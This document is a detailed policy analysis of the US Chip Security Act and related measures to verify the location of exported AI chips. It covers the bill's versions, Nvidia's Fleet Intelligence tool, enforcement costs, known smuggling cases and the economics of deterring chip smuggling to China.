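No general US rule currently requires exporters to check an AI chip's location or find out why it has stopped responding. The Chip Security Act would change that for exported chips. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in the House in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in the Senate. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan also called on the government to explore location verification, Transformer reported.

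The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–0 on 26 March 2026 to approve a rewritten bill, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The Senate's version of that act included a companion text, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*.

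The House and Senate then had to agree on a single defence bill. In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House backing, that got another chip bill removed from the defence package. This time congressional leaders agreed to include the Chip Security Act. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last to agree, on 3 December. When the journalist Maggie Eastland reported this the next day, Congress had not yet released the final text, and both chambers still had to vote on it. The defence bill looks likely to pass, because Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

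### Which chips and companies the Act would cover

The best guide to the details is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), submitted for the House defence bill on 28 June. The final wording may differ, though people familiar with the negotiations told Eastland that the changes were minimal.

The amendment covers advanced processors, and computers containing them, that are designed or marketed for data centres. It leaves out central processors and the chips in network switches. It also seems to leave out gaming cards such as the RTX 4090, which made up about a quarter of the Nvidia GPUs that Lava found at Chinese internet addresses.

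Under the requirement, a chip must have a "chip security mechanism" when someone exports it, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. The mechanism can be any method that reliably verifies whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern". Destinations of concern are China and all other countries under a US arms embargo, plus any country the Commerce Department adds.

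The amendment leaves Commerce to decide, in its regulations, which company has to carry out the check. Nvidia, the server makers and the distributors are the obvious candidates. TSMC probably would not have to do it, because the amendment does not direct Commerce to apply the requirement to companies that only manufacture chips. But Commerce could demand information about a chip's location and user from almost anyone in the supply chain, including companies that guard or distribute the chip. The 2025 bill let Commerce demand this only from companies with an export licence or other authorisation.

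The Act exempts chips inside the United States, so a smuggler who poses as a US customer and hides the export would not face a location check. Hao Global bought its chips from a supplier in North Carolina, and the front company in the Florida case was in Tampa. Those two cases involved about 2,200 chips that reached China, far fewer than the Supermicro case, but this route would become more attractive if the Act made other routes harder.

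Chips already abroad when the rule took effect would also be exempt until someone re-exported or transferred them. Honest resellers would then have to comply, but smugglers who already violate export controls would violate this rule too.

### What counts as verification

Huizenga's amendment accepts four kinds of mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic written confirmation by a company that it can account for all the chips
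- ping-based location verification with a trusted landmark server
- any other method, or combination of methods, that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that the chip has not gone to a destination of concern

The bill calls the written confirmations "attestations", but they are unrelated to the signed messages that a chip produces. A company headquartered in the United States, or its subsidiary, can provide one if it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. A US cloud company that runs its own data centre in Malaysia could therefore provide one, but a server maker could not do so for servers it has sold and no longer runs.

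The amendment also lets Commerce accept confirmations from any other company it considers reliable. An earlier draft, filed with the House Rules Committee in July 2025, did not list these other companies. The condition about continuous control mentions only US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries, so it is unclear whether a foreign company would have to meet it. Commerce could apply the same condition to every company. Otherwise, a local cloud provider with good political connections might be able to vouch for itself.

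### Who chooses the method

The Act's effect on smuggling depends heavily on who chooses among these methods. The June amendment gives that choice to Commerce, which may set different requirements for different regions and companies according to the risk of diversion. Commerce could prescribe a method for each type of buyer or let companies pick. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, instead describes the choice as belonging to companies.

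If companies could pick the verification method, honest ones would probably choose the cheapest, and smugglers would choose the easiest to fool. The average quality of the checks would therefore matter little compared with the quality of the weakest permitted method. In the Supermicro case, the weakest method would probably have been the audit, since the alleged replicas could not have answered a ping.

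The amendment also does not require audits to be unannounced. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a blog post by a writer who claims no legal expertise, criticises the word "periodic" for this reason. An owner who knows the date of an audit can borrow chips or build dummies. The criticism is sound, but Commerce could require surprise audits in its regulations, since nothing in the amendment prevents them.

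A stricter rule would require network checks for foreign buyers wherever the hardware and connection allow them. It would accept written confirmations only from companies that run the chips themselves, and would require short-notice inspections of sites without internet. The amendment gives Commerce the power to write such a rule, but also to write one under which most foreign buyers had an annual inventory and never installed any software. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the Act, told reporters that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", but the amendment does not guarantee that.

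### What changed between 2025 and 2026

The 2025 bill, archived by AGORA as *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), was shorter and stricter. It required every covered chip to have location verification before export. It defined security mechanisms broadly but did not list audits or company confirmations as ways to comply. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga said the committee's version had benefited from technical help from the administration and feedback from industry.

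| | May 2025 bill | Committee version, March 2026 | Defence-bill amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Location verification on every covered chip | A mechanism to verify whether a chip was diverted, as far as practicable | The same, as far as it fits Commerce's own recommendations |
| Deadline | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year |
| Reporting to BIS | Licence holders must report credible information about diversion or tampering | The final rule must include a duty to report chips that the check could not clear | The final rule may include that duty |
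| Stronger mechanisms later | Study within one year; Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Study within two years; Commerce may require them | Same as March |

The change to reporting could matter most. Under the 2025 bill, an exporter had to tell BIS if it obtained credible information that a chip was somewhere other than the place on the licence, or with a different user. A chip that stopped responding might not have counted as credible information. The March version, which Rehman quotes, was stricter on this point. It required a report whenever the mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a destination of concern, after a reasonable time for repairs. The June amendment keeps that wording but lets Commerce decide whether to impose the duty. If Commerce left it out, a seller with a working location check could find that a thousand chips had stopped responding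 and have no duty under this provision to tell anyone.

The 2026 versions are also narrower, covering only diversion to China and other destinations of concern. The 2025 bill covered other undeclared moves too, such as a chip moving from its declared site in Malaysia to an undeclared one in Thailand. Such a move is not smuggling as defined here, but it is often a step towards smuggling.

All of these versions allow Commerce to keep a record of each chip's location and user, but none requires it. A random audit would be much harder without that record.

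The deadlines would put any effect about a year away. If the president signed the defence bill on 20 December 2026, Huizenga's amendment would require Commerce to:

- report its recommendations to Congress by mid-July 2027
- propose regulations by mid-September 2027
- issue the final rule by 20 December 2027

Commerce would have only about three months after proposing the rule to collect comments, respond to them and issue the final rule. Under the 2025 bill, the requirement would have been due by mid-June 2027. The first assessment of stronger mechanisms would be due in December 2028, and Commerce would then have two more years to decide whether to require them.

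Commerce may act before these deadlines. If it does not, and smuggling continues at the rate of Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025, the equivalent of about 480,000 more H100s would enter China before the rule exists. The licences that BIS has required for several Southeast Asian countries since November may reduce that figure.

### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's own requirements could take effect sooner. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for checking which chips a customer has and where they are. The data would be available for Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery, and created a chief compliance officer post that reports to both the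 chief executive and the board.

These are real improvements on checking a buyer's paperwork once, before the sale. Nvidia can also impose them without waiting for Congress, by making future sales depend on them. But they apply only to specialised AI cloud providers outside the United States, and only to some of those. The requirement therefore appears to leave out:

- AI cloud providers in the United States
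- large cloud companies that do not specialise in AI
- companies, universities and government bodies that buy chips for their own use
- resellers

The definition affects which of the known cases the requirement would cover. Megaspeed is the kind of customer it seems designed for. It would not have covered Hao Global or the property company in Tampa, because they were in the United States and were not cloud providers. The two most important cases after Megaspeed are harder to classify. In the Supermicro case, Company-1 ordered servers as if for its own use. In the Taiwanese case, the declared buyer was a Japanese company that the accused allegedly wanted to use as a transit point. If Nvidia decided that neither company was a cloud provider, the requirement would not cover them.

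Coverage is also still small. The tool covers about 100,000 GPUs, fewer than Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. Even if all of them were B200s, they would have the computing power of about 250,000 H100s, roughly 1% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's figures. The new requirement should raise that share, but Nvidia has not said by how much.

Nvidia can also change a company policy at any time, and the policy does not bind other chip designers, such as AMD. The policy leaves Nvidia in charge of the system, even though Nvidia would lose customers over bad results. The Act could reduce this conflict of interest by requiring Nvidia to report chips that it cannot clear, but only if Commerce includes that duty in the final rule.

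Fleet Intelligence might satisfy the Act. Commerce would have to decide whether Nvidia's servers count as trusted landmarks and whether the software is secure enough. Accepting the tool seems easier to justify for Blackwell chips, which can use its cryptographic attestation, than for the H100 and H200, which cannot.

### What the checks would cost

The network equipment for a location check is cheap. IAPS estimated in 2024 that setting up a ping-based scheme and maintaining it for several years would cost less than $1 million. If "several" means three years and the scheme uses 100 landmarks, that budget allows about $3,300 a year per landmark. This could plausibly cover small rented cloud servers, like those in the H100 prototype, but it leaves little for staff.

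Even on a more generous budget of $25,000 a year per landmark, 100 landmarks would cost $2.5 million a year and 500 would cost $12.5 million. Spread over the 100,000 GPUs that Fleet Intelligence already covers, $12.5 million is $125 per GPU per year. That is less than 0.2% of the US price of a B300, which is about $69,000 per chip when bought in an eight-chip server. The share would fall with more chips, because each landmark can serve many of them.

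Inspection costs are different because most of the expense is in getting people to the site. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) assumes that a BIS employee costs $240,000 a year, or about $5,000 per working week. If two employees spent a week on each inspection, including travel and paperwork, and their fares and hotels added $5,000, each inspection would cost about $15,000. That is $1.50 per chip at a site with 10,000 chips, but almost $1,900 per chip at a site with a single eight-chip server.

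On those assumptions, inspecting 1,000 sites once a year would cost $15 million and take about 40 full-time inspectors. That is a modest sum compared with the chip trade, but BIS is already short of staff, and an annual inspection shows where the chips are on only one day of the year. By contrast, running a network check every day costs little more than running it once a month.

CSET also found network checks the more cost-effective of the two methods in a cost-benefit comparison published alongside its 2026 report. It concluded that the best approach would probably combine them with a small number of physical inspections. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a similar arrangement, in which an unusual result from a network check prompts a video inspection or a site visit. This seems the right approach, because inspectors could concentrate on sites where chips had stopped responding while network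 checks covered the much larger number of chips that were where they should be.

The cost to the government also looks small. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the committee's version would create work for 10 more BIS employees and cost $12 million between 2026 and 2031. The estimate covers writing regulations, processing licence applications, identifying unlicensed exporters and reporting to Congress. The office does not mention visits to foreign data centres or investigations of chips that fail a check. If BIS had to do much of this work itself, $12 million would be too low.

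The same estimate puts the cost of the bill's private-sector mandate below $214 million a year, but this counts only the cost of giving Commerce information on request. The office did not estimate the cost of location checks for licensed exports. Nobody has a legal right to an export licence, so checks required as a condition of one do not count as part of the mandate. BIS now requires licences for more destinations, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains, so more of the true cost falls outside that figure.

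Companies' largest cost would probably be staff time. Data-centre operators would need to install software, open their firewalls to the landmarks and keep records of chips they move, repair or scrap. Hoefer is right that honest companies would do most of the work, as they do under any inspection system. But the burden per chip appears low, and large US cloud companies could avoid most of it by using written confirmations.

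### Whether the technology is ready

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this".

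Foster, who supports the bill, said Nvidia never put this in writing. MIT Technology Review interviewed him and asked Nvidia for confirmation, but Nvidia did not respond, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). But Nvidia's announcement on 30 November supports his account. A company would be unlikely to make customers use a location tool, and offer the results for government audits, if it thought the tool could not work.

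Calling location verification "infeasible" is therefore hard to defend for Nvidia's recent chips. "Untested" is fairer, because nobody has published a test against an owner who was trying to cheat. The trade group also represents other chip designers, and Nvidia's progress does not prove that their products can do the same.

This disagreement could have legal consequences because Huizenga's amendment limits the first set of requirements to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law. If Commerce decided that network checks were not ready by then, it could base its rule on audits and written confirmations. Fleet Intelligence makes that decision harder to justify, at least for Nvidia's chips.

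### Security and kill switches

Nvidia has also opposed building new controls into its chips, under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A back door is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely. Nvidia's worry is reasonable, because anyone who stole access to such a feature could shut down hospitals, banks or laboratories that relied on the chips.

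The 2025 bill gave critics some grounds for concern because it directed Commerce to study how to modify the way smuggled chips function and how to verify what kind of work a chip is doing. The June amendment drops both. It also states that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area), a physical change to the hardware, or anything that meaningfully weakens cybersecurity.

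The Act does not order Commerce to require back doors or kill switches, but it also does not forbid Commerce to require them under another law, and the amendment expressly preserves the department's other enforcement powers. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, therefore overstates the protection when it says the Act "explicitly forbids" these features. Congress could remove the doubt by writing that Commerce may not require a kill switch under any law.

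A ping-based check does not need one, because it only identifies the chip and times its reply. The extra software and location records still bring security risks, though data-centre operators already accept similar risks when they install monitoring tools. The exposed tools that Lava found show that these risks are not negligible.

Some foreign buyers may suspect that the United States would add stronger controls later, and the research behind location verification gives that suspicion some basis. IAPS wrote in 2024 that regulators might in future lock or slow down chips in restricted places if manufacturers added the necessary features. The current bill does not call for this, but a buyer who expects to use a chip for five years has to consider what later laws might require.

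### Foreign buyers' trust

Sellers could lose business if customers came to see American chips as instruments of US policy. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, raises the question of whether measures like the Act would preserve global trust in US technology. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, and referred to American calls for tracking features in advanced chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

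The episode shows that a tracking proposal can cause trouble for Nvidia in China even before it becomes law. It is weaker evidence that buyers elsewhere would stop buying Nvidia's chips. The Chinese government had another reason to cast doubt on the H20, because it wants Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. Chinese buyers have since paid almost twice the US price for smuggled B300 servers, which suggests that fear of back doors has not deterred all of them.

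A legitimate cloud provider in Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates is a better test, because it can buy Nvidia's chips legally and might have other options. It could reasonably object to sending location data to an American company or agency. Huizenga's amendment directs Commerce to make allowances for countries whose laws protect personal data or require companies to store it locally. The design in which a chip certifies only that it is in a permitted area would also ease this concern.

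Foreign buyers might get looser export controls in return. The amendment requires Commerce to recommend any ways to loosen them for chips that have security mechanisms. A buyer in Kuala Lumpur might prefer a location check if agreeing to it meant getting a licence in weeks instead of months. The amendment does not guarantee faster licences, and Commerce could recommend no change.

If foreign chips became a serious threat, Commerce could waive the Act's requirements, but only after finding that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on US competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and that its other powers had not solved the problem. It would also have to send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis at least 30 days before the waiver. Neither side has published an estimate of how many sales would be lost because of the Act. The best available evidence will probably come from Nvidia's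 own requirement, since the cloud providers it covers will have to decide whether to install Fleet Intelligence or buy their chips from another company.

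## What happens after a chip fails a check

A failed location check gives the seller a reason to question the customer and, if the answers are poor, to refuse further orders. It does not switch the chip off or bring it back from China. Fines and prosecutions come later and depend on BIS, the Justice Department and often a foreign government.

### From a missing reply to a penalty

The company that runs the check notices the problem first. That company is Nvidia for Fleet Intelligence, and under the Chip Security Act it could also be a server maker or distributor. The usual sign of smuggling would be a missing reply.

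The seller would then ask the customer where the chips are. Nvidia has already done something similar without a location check. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025), citing The Information, reports that by December 2024 Nvidia had asked Supermicro and Dell to audit customers in Southeast Asia and confirm that they still had their servers. Asking takes days, but a customer can stall for months by saying its building is not ready, so the seller needs to set a deadline.

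Refusing further orders is the quickest penalty available because the seller doesn't have to prove anything. BIS can also act quickly. In August 2025, it froze shipments to Company-1 within days of Supermicro's audit.

Whether the seller must also tell BIS depends on the final rule. Even without that duty, a large batch of chips that don't respond to location checks would probably count as a warning sign that obliges the seller to inquire before selling more. Grunewald and Fist note that BIS can impose civil penalties on a company without showing that the company knew of a violation, but is reportedly reluctant to do so. A dated record of warnings the seller ignored should make such a case easier to bring.

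BIS's usual next step is an end-use check, in which an official visits the buyer to see whether the goods are there. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes the procedure. An analyst picks a shipment and notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An officer visits the site, and a supervisor then chooses one of three ratings:

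- favourable, if the buyer is using the goods as the rules allow
- unfavourable, if there are signs of diversion or another breach
- unverified, if the officer could not finish the check, for example because the buyer would not co-operate or nobody could establish what had happened to the goods

The advance notice gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare, as the Supermicro defendants allegedly did.

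An unfavourable rating should lead to an investigation, and an unfavourable or unverified rating should put the buyer on an internal watch list. The Inspector General found that this often did not happen. The audit looked at checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, of which 38 were unfavourable and 94 unverified. BIS staff opened no investigative lead for seven of the unfavourable checks. For the unverified checks, they put the buyer on the watch list promptly in 26 cases, took more than a year in 23, and never did so in 15. In one case, a company supposedly based in Hong Kong had no premises there. The officer recommended adding the company to the public Unverified List, but nobody nominated it.

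These checks did not concern AI chips, and BIS blamed the delays partly on the rush of work after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It has since agreed to require supervisors to confirm the follow-up before they close a check. Still, the audit is the best public evidence of what BIS does after a failed check, and it suggests that more failed checks would not automatically lead to more action. The watch list also flags only companies that apply for export licences. Most Southeast Asian buyers of AI chips did not need a licence until November 2026, so the list would have done little to stop them.

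Formal penalties are slow. The Inspector General reports that BIS generally takes four to five years to investigate and close a case. The Supermicro case moved much faster. The indictment came seven months after the company's audit, but the first sentencing will come more than two years after the audit.

BIS's head of enforcement told Congress that the maximum civil fine is about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher (Peters, 2026, in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). That can be a serious sum for an established company, but a shell company like Hao Global, which had almost no assets, may be unable to pay it.

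### Where the process stalls abroad

Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS can fine a foreign company on its own authority. Collecting the money is harder without help from another government.

Malaysia has a better legal basis for helping than Singapore does because of the export permit rule it introduced in July 2025. Its trade ministry says it never gave a permit to Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*. If Speedmatrix has exported restricted chips from Malaysia since the rule took effect, it has broken Malaysian law as well as US rules, and Malaysian customs officers can pursue it themselves.

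BIS can do little inside China. Grunewald and Fist report that Chinese law and an agreement between the US and China limit its investigations there. In 2023, BIS put 31 parties in China on the Unverified List because it could not schedule end-use checks with them in time, according to Kurland (2024). Once a chip is in China, BIS's realistic targets are therefore the companies and brokers outside China that handled it.

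### How many alarms BIS could follow up

BIS has more money than it did in 2025, when Grunewald and Fist described its shortages. Congress gave it $235 million for fiscal 2026, and the administration has requested $450 million for fiscal 2027, according to *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026). The enforcement unit would get most of the increase. The unit's 2026 and 2027 figures below come from *FY27 BIS Budget*, by Kessler (2026), the head of BIS.

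| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for all of BIS | $191 million | $235 million | $450 million |
| Budget for enforcement | $87 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | – | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 11 | 25 | 65 |

The 11 officials in the 2025 column are export control officers, who carry out most end-use checks. Kamlager-Dove (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33*, gives that number and says one officer often covers several countries. Kessler's 25 may include other staff, so the number of inspectors may not have more than doubled.

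Grunewald and Fist counted six officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia in 2025. BIS does not appear to have published a newer count for the region. If Asia kept its share of the total, about 14 of 25 officials abroad would be there. Gerut reports that Congress has also provided for an officer in Taiwan. That should help with cases like the one in Keelung.

The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, up from just over 1,400 in 60 countries the year before, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. Its 11 officers posted abroad did 88% of the checks, an average of almost 150 each, or about three a week. These checks cover every kind of controlled product, from aircraft parts to chemicals, and only some concern AI chips.

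US enforcement agents were also busy, with an average of 26 cases and 19 leads each, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that his enforcement resources were still "spread too thin". More hiring will help, but new investigators need training, and complicated cases will still take years.

Under the assumptions used earlier to estimate costs, visiting 1,000 data centres once a year would take about 40 full-time inspectors, more than BIS has abroad for all products combined. Avellar and Grunewald suggest letting accredited private auditors do some of this work. That seems sensible for routine visits, but no accreditation system exists yet, and BIS would have to ensure the auditors were independent of the companies they inspected.

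### Sorting false alarms from smuggling

Suppose a location check covers 1 million chips, and 1% of them don't respond for innocent reasons such as repairs, unfinished buildings or firewalls that block the connection. That would leave 10,000 chips to account for. If BIS made a separate site visit for each one, it would need to do more than five times as many end-use checks as it completed for all products in 2025.

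A seller can tell smuggling from ordinary failures by grouping the silent chips by customer. If 1,000 customers have 1,000 chips each, an honest customer would have about 10 silent chips on average. If chips fail independently, the chance that an honest customer has 25 or more is less than 1 in 20,000, so the seller could use 25 as its threshold and expect almost no false alarms. A customer that had sent half its chips to China would have about 500 silent ones, far above the threshold.

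A smuggler could stay below the threshold by taking about 15 chips from each customer. But they would need the help of all 1,000 customers to get 15,000 chips, whereas Company-1 alone allegedly bought servers with about 80,000. Grouping therefore misses some small-scale smuggling but produces a manageable list of large cases.

Chips at one site often fail checks together, though. A power cut can take a whole data centre offline, and construction delays can leave thousands of new chips in their boxes. Each chip's history helps distinguish these cases. If chips responded every day for a year and then all stopped within the same minute, the likely explanation is a power or network fault, and most should soon respond again. If a new customer has taken delivery of 5,000 chips and none has ever responded, the seller should hold the next order until someone has seen the chips working.

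Chips that owners retire without reporting it would add to the total. At a replacement rate of 0.45% a year, owners of 1 million chips would retire 4,500 annually. After two years without reports, the number of chips not responding for innocent reasons would have nearly doubled, to 19,000.

### Would a check have caught the known cases?

The known smuggling cases give a rough test of what acting on failed checks could achieve. The results below assume that each seller had required every chip to respond to a location check within 30 days of delivery, and had stopped supplying any customer that could not explain within another 30 days why many of its chips had not responded. They also assume that the prosecutors' accounts are correct.

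| Case | Would there have been an alarm? | Earliest likely alarm | Chips gone before supply stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | Yes | A month after the first deliveries | About 6,700 of 80,000 |
| Megaspeed | Yes, possibly a false one | October 2024 or earlier | Unknown |
| Taiwanese servers | Yes | February 2026 | Possibly all 592 |
| Hao Global | Only if the seller also checked chips sold inside the US | A month after collection | Possibly all 1,776 |
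| Florida property company | Probably not | None | All 400 |

The benefit is largest in the Supermicro case. Company-1 bought its servers, which held 80,000 chips, over about two years, or roughly 3,300 chips a month if the orders were evenly spread. A two-month delay would have let about 6,700 chips through, and fewer if the early orders were smaller. The conspirators would not have obtained the rest, at least until they found another front company.

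That estimate depends on the seller acting on time. If Company-1 had gained four more months by claiming that the servers were in storage, about 20,000 chips would have been smuggled. An inspector could have tested that claim by requesting a signed message from some of the stored servers, which the dummies could not have sent. The alarms would also have needed to reach someone outside the sales department, because people in that department were allegedly helping the customer.

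An alarm would have added less in Megaspeed's case, because US officials were already suspicious. A BIS official visited the company's Malaysian data centre in September 2024 and found Nvidia hardware still in its original boxes, according to *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic account of a New York Times investigation. The officials worried that someone might ship the boxes elsewhere after the inspection, but they had no proof. If the chips in those boxes had not responded to a location check by October, BIS could have gone back and asked to see them.

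The Megaspeed case is a warning about relying on alarms. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list nine months after the visit, and it went on the Entity List 26 months after the visit. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* reports Nvidia's argument that the Commerce Department had permitted the shipments that continued in between. The officials had a reason to be suspicious throughout, but either they did not think it was strong enough to justify cutting off a large customer, or nobody decided whether to do so.

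Megaspeed also shows how many chips might fail to report for innocent reasons. If Nvidia is right that it has now identified substantially all of the company's chips, tens of thousands of them could have sat in warehouses without reporting, and none need have gone to China. A seller that cut off supply after 60 days would then have punished a legitimate customer for slow construction. The seller could reduce that risk by delivering new chips only as fast as the customer installed the earlier ones.

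A 60-day rule would probably have been too slow for the Taiwanese scheme. Supermicro delivered the servers in January and March 2026, so chips would first have failed to reply in February. A seller that acted within a couple of weeks could have held back the March delivery, but one that gave the customer until mid-March or later might have stopped none of the servers that reached China. It would be safer to withhold a new customer's second delivery until the chips in the first have replied.

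The Hao Global case shows the limits of a rule that applies only to exports. The Wire China describes an order that Alan Hsu placed with Lenovo for 2,400 H100 and H200 chips, split into three transactions. Hsu allegedly named a Thai AI company as the end user but collected the chips inside the United States. Lenovo could have asked for a reply from Thailand, and would then have risked only the first shipment of 256 chips before the deadline. But under the Chip Security Act, the exporter might be Hao Global itself, which would be unlikely to report its own smuggling.

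BIS agents stopped that first shipment in Atlanta, and Hsu then changed tactics. BIS detained 705 shipments of all kinds in fiscal 2025. Border searches will remain important for chips that smugglers buy in the United States, because a failed check a month later would usually come after the chips had left the country.

The Florida scheme would probably have escaped location checks altogether, because it also used a US front company and the chips that got through were A100s, which Nvidia's current tool does not cover.

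### Hidden trackers in shipments

US authorities already have another way to find diverted chips, which is to secretly put location trackers in some shipments that they consider likely to go to China, according to two people who spoke to Reuters (summarised in I-Connect007's *U.S. Uses Secret Trackers to Trace AI Chips Diverted to China*, 2025). Five people in the server supply chain knew of trackers in Dell and Supermicro shipments. The authorities usually hid the trackers, some about the size of a smartphone, in the packaging, but in one case in 2024 they put them inside the servers.

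A tracker can follow a server that is switched off, as servers usually are when smugglers move them. It can also show that the server is in China, which a chip's failure to reply to a location check cannot. Prosecutors can use the tracker's route as evidence against the people who handled the server along the way.

The disadvantage of trackers is that the authorities have to choose the right shipment in advance, and they track only a small number. Smugglers also know about the trackers. In a US court document, one alleged smuggler tells another to look for them "carefully". In the Supermicro case, a logistics company moved the servers into unmarked boxes, so a tracker in the original packaging might have stayed behind in Southeast Asia. A tracker inside a server would have been harder to find, but installing one means opening the machine without the buyer noticing.

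Trackers and location checks would work better together. If hundreds of a customer's chips have never responded to a location check, its next delivery is a good candidate for a tracker. If that delivery goes to the declared data centre, the customer may just have a bad network or an unfinished building. If it goes to Shenzhen, BIS can freeze the customer's remaining orders within days, and investigators will know which freight company to question first.

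## Whether a check that can be evaded still deters smugglers

Most smugglers do it for the money, so a location check that they can sometimes evade can still reduce smuggling if it makes the trade less profitable or slows it down. The size of the effect depends mostly on how much smugglers earn and how much they lose when chips don't respond to the check.

### When smuggling pays

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money on something else. Leaving aside attitudes to risk, smuggling pays as long as:

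chance of escape × gain > chance of getting caught × loss

A smuggler breaks even on average when the chance of getting caught is gain ÷ (gain + loss), and should expect to lose money if the chance is higher.

In one deal on Epoch AI's list, a broker reportedly bought about 4,800 chips for $180 million and resold them for $230 million, a gain of $50 million. If getting caught means losing the chips, the broker would lose $180 million, and would break even if the chance of getting caught were 50 ÷ 230, or about 22%. At a 10% chance, the broker could expect to make $27 million, and at 30%, to lose $19 million.

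This deal had a fairly thin margin. Epoch AI says resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times the server maker's price, which would put the break-even chance between 33% and 50%. The table compares the deal with another on Epoch AI's list and with two market prices. The B200 premium comes from *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (Wu and Olcott, 2025), the Financial Times investigation behind the $1 billion sales estimate. The B300 prices come from Reuters.

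| Goods | Cost | Resale price | Break-even chance of losing the goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 4,800 chips | $180 million | $230 million | 22% |
| B200 servers, mid-2025 | US price | About 1.5 times the US price | 33% |
| One B300 server, 2026 | $550,000 | $1 million | 45% |
| About 2,000 chips | About $50 million | $103 million | 51% |

The true break-even points are lower because smugglers also pay for freight, front companies and other middlemen. If those costs were $10 million in the 4,800-chip deal, its break-even chance would fall to about 17%.

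Epoch AI's median detection rate, 25%, is already higher than the 22% in the first row, yet smuggling continued. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the detection rate includes smuggling discovered years later, when the chips are running in China and the smugglers have been paid. The 22% is the chance of losing the goods before the buyer pays for them.

Losing the goods costs smugglers much more. In the Taiwanese case, customs officers stopped 56 of the 130 servers, or 43%. At the US price, those 56 cost about $31 million, more than the $21.2 million profit that prosecutors allege. If the profit figure leaves out the stopped servers, and the organisers had to pay for them, the scheme lost money overall.

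People who arrange smuggling do not always bear that loss. The Wire China reports that a Hong Kong logistics company wired Alan Hsu $1.5 million in January 2025, and that two days later Hsu paid Lenovo that amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order. A broker who uses the customer's money mainly risks losing a fee and going to prison.

This may help explain why Hsu's ring kept operating after agents detained its shipment in Atlanta. It switched to warehouses around New York, where workers allegedly relabelled the chips under a made-up brand before others exported them to Canada as "adapters". When agents quietly removed chips from a New Jersey warehouse in May 2025, the smugglers thought thieves had taken them and paid a $1 million ransom to an undercover agent. US authorities seized about $50 million worth of chips from the scheme, according to The Washington Times (2025).

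### When the alarm comes after delivery

A location check usually raises an alarm only after delivery, when the chips may already be in China and the smuggler has made a profit on them. If the seller then refuses further orders, the smuggler loses future supply.

Suppose a front company receives regular shipments, and after each one the seller cuts it off with probability *p*. The company is certain to get its first shipment, gets its second with probability 1 − *p*, its third with probability (1 − *p*)², and so on, for an average total of 1/*p* shipments. Raising *p* from 5% to 25% reduces that average from 20 shipments to four. If the company makes $50 million in profit on each shipment, its average lifetime profit would fall from $1 billion to $200 million.

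That is a large reduction, but the smuggler would still make $50 million even if the seller always cut off the customer after one shipment. A check that works only after delivery can't make smuggling unprofitable unless a new front company costs more to set up than its shipments are worth.

Registering a shell company costs far less than that. Grunewald and Fist say that anyone can typically set one up online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars. If that were all a smuggler needed, a new company could replace the old one almost immediately.

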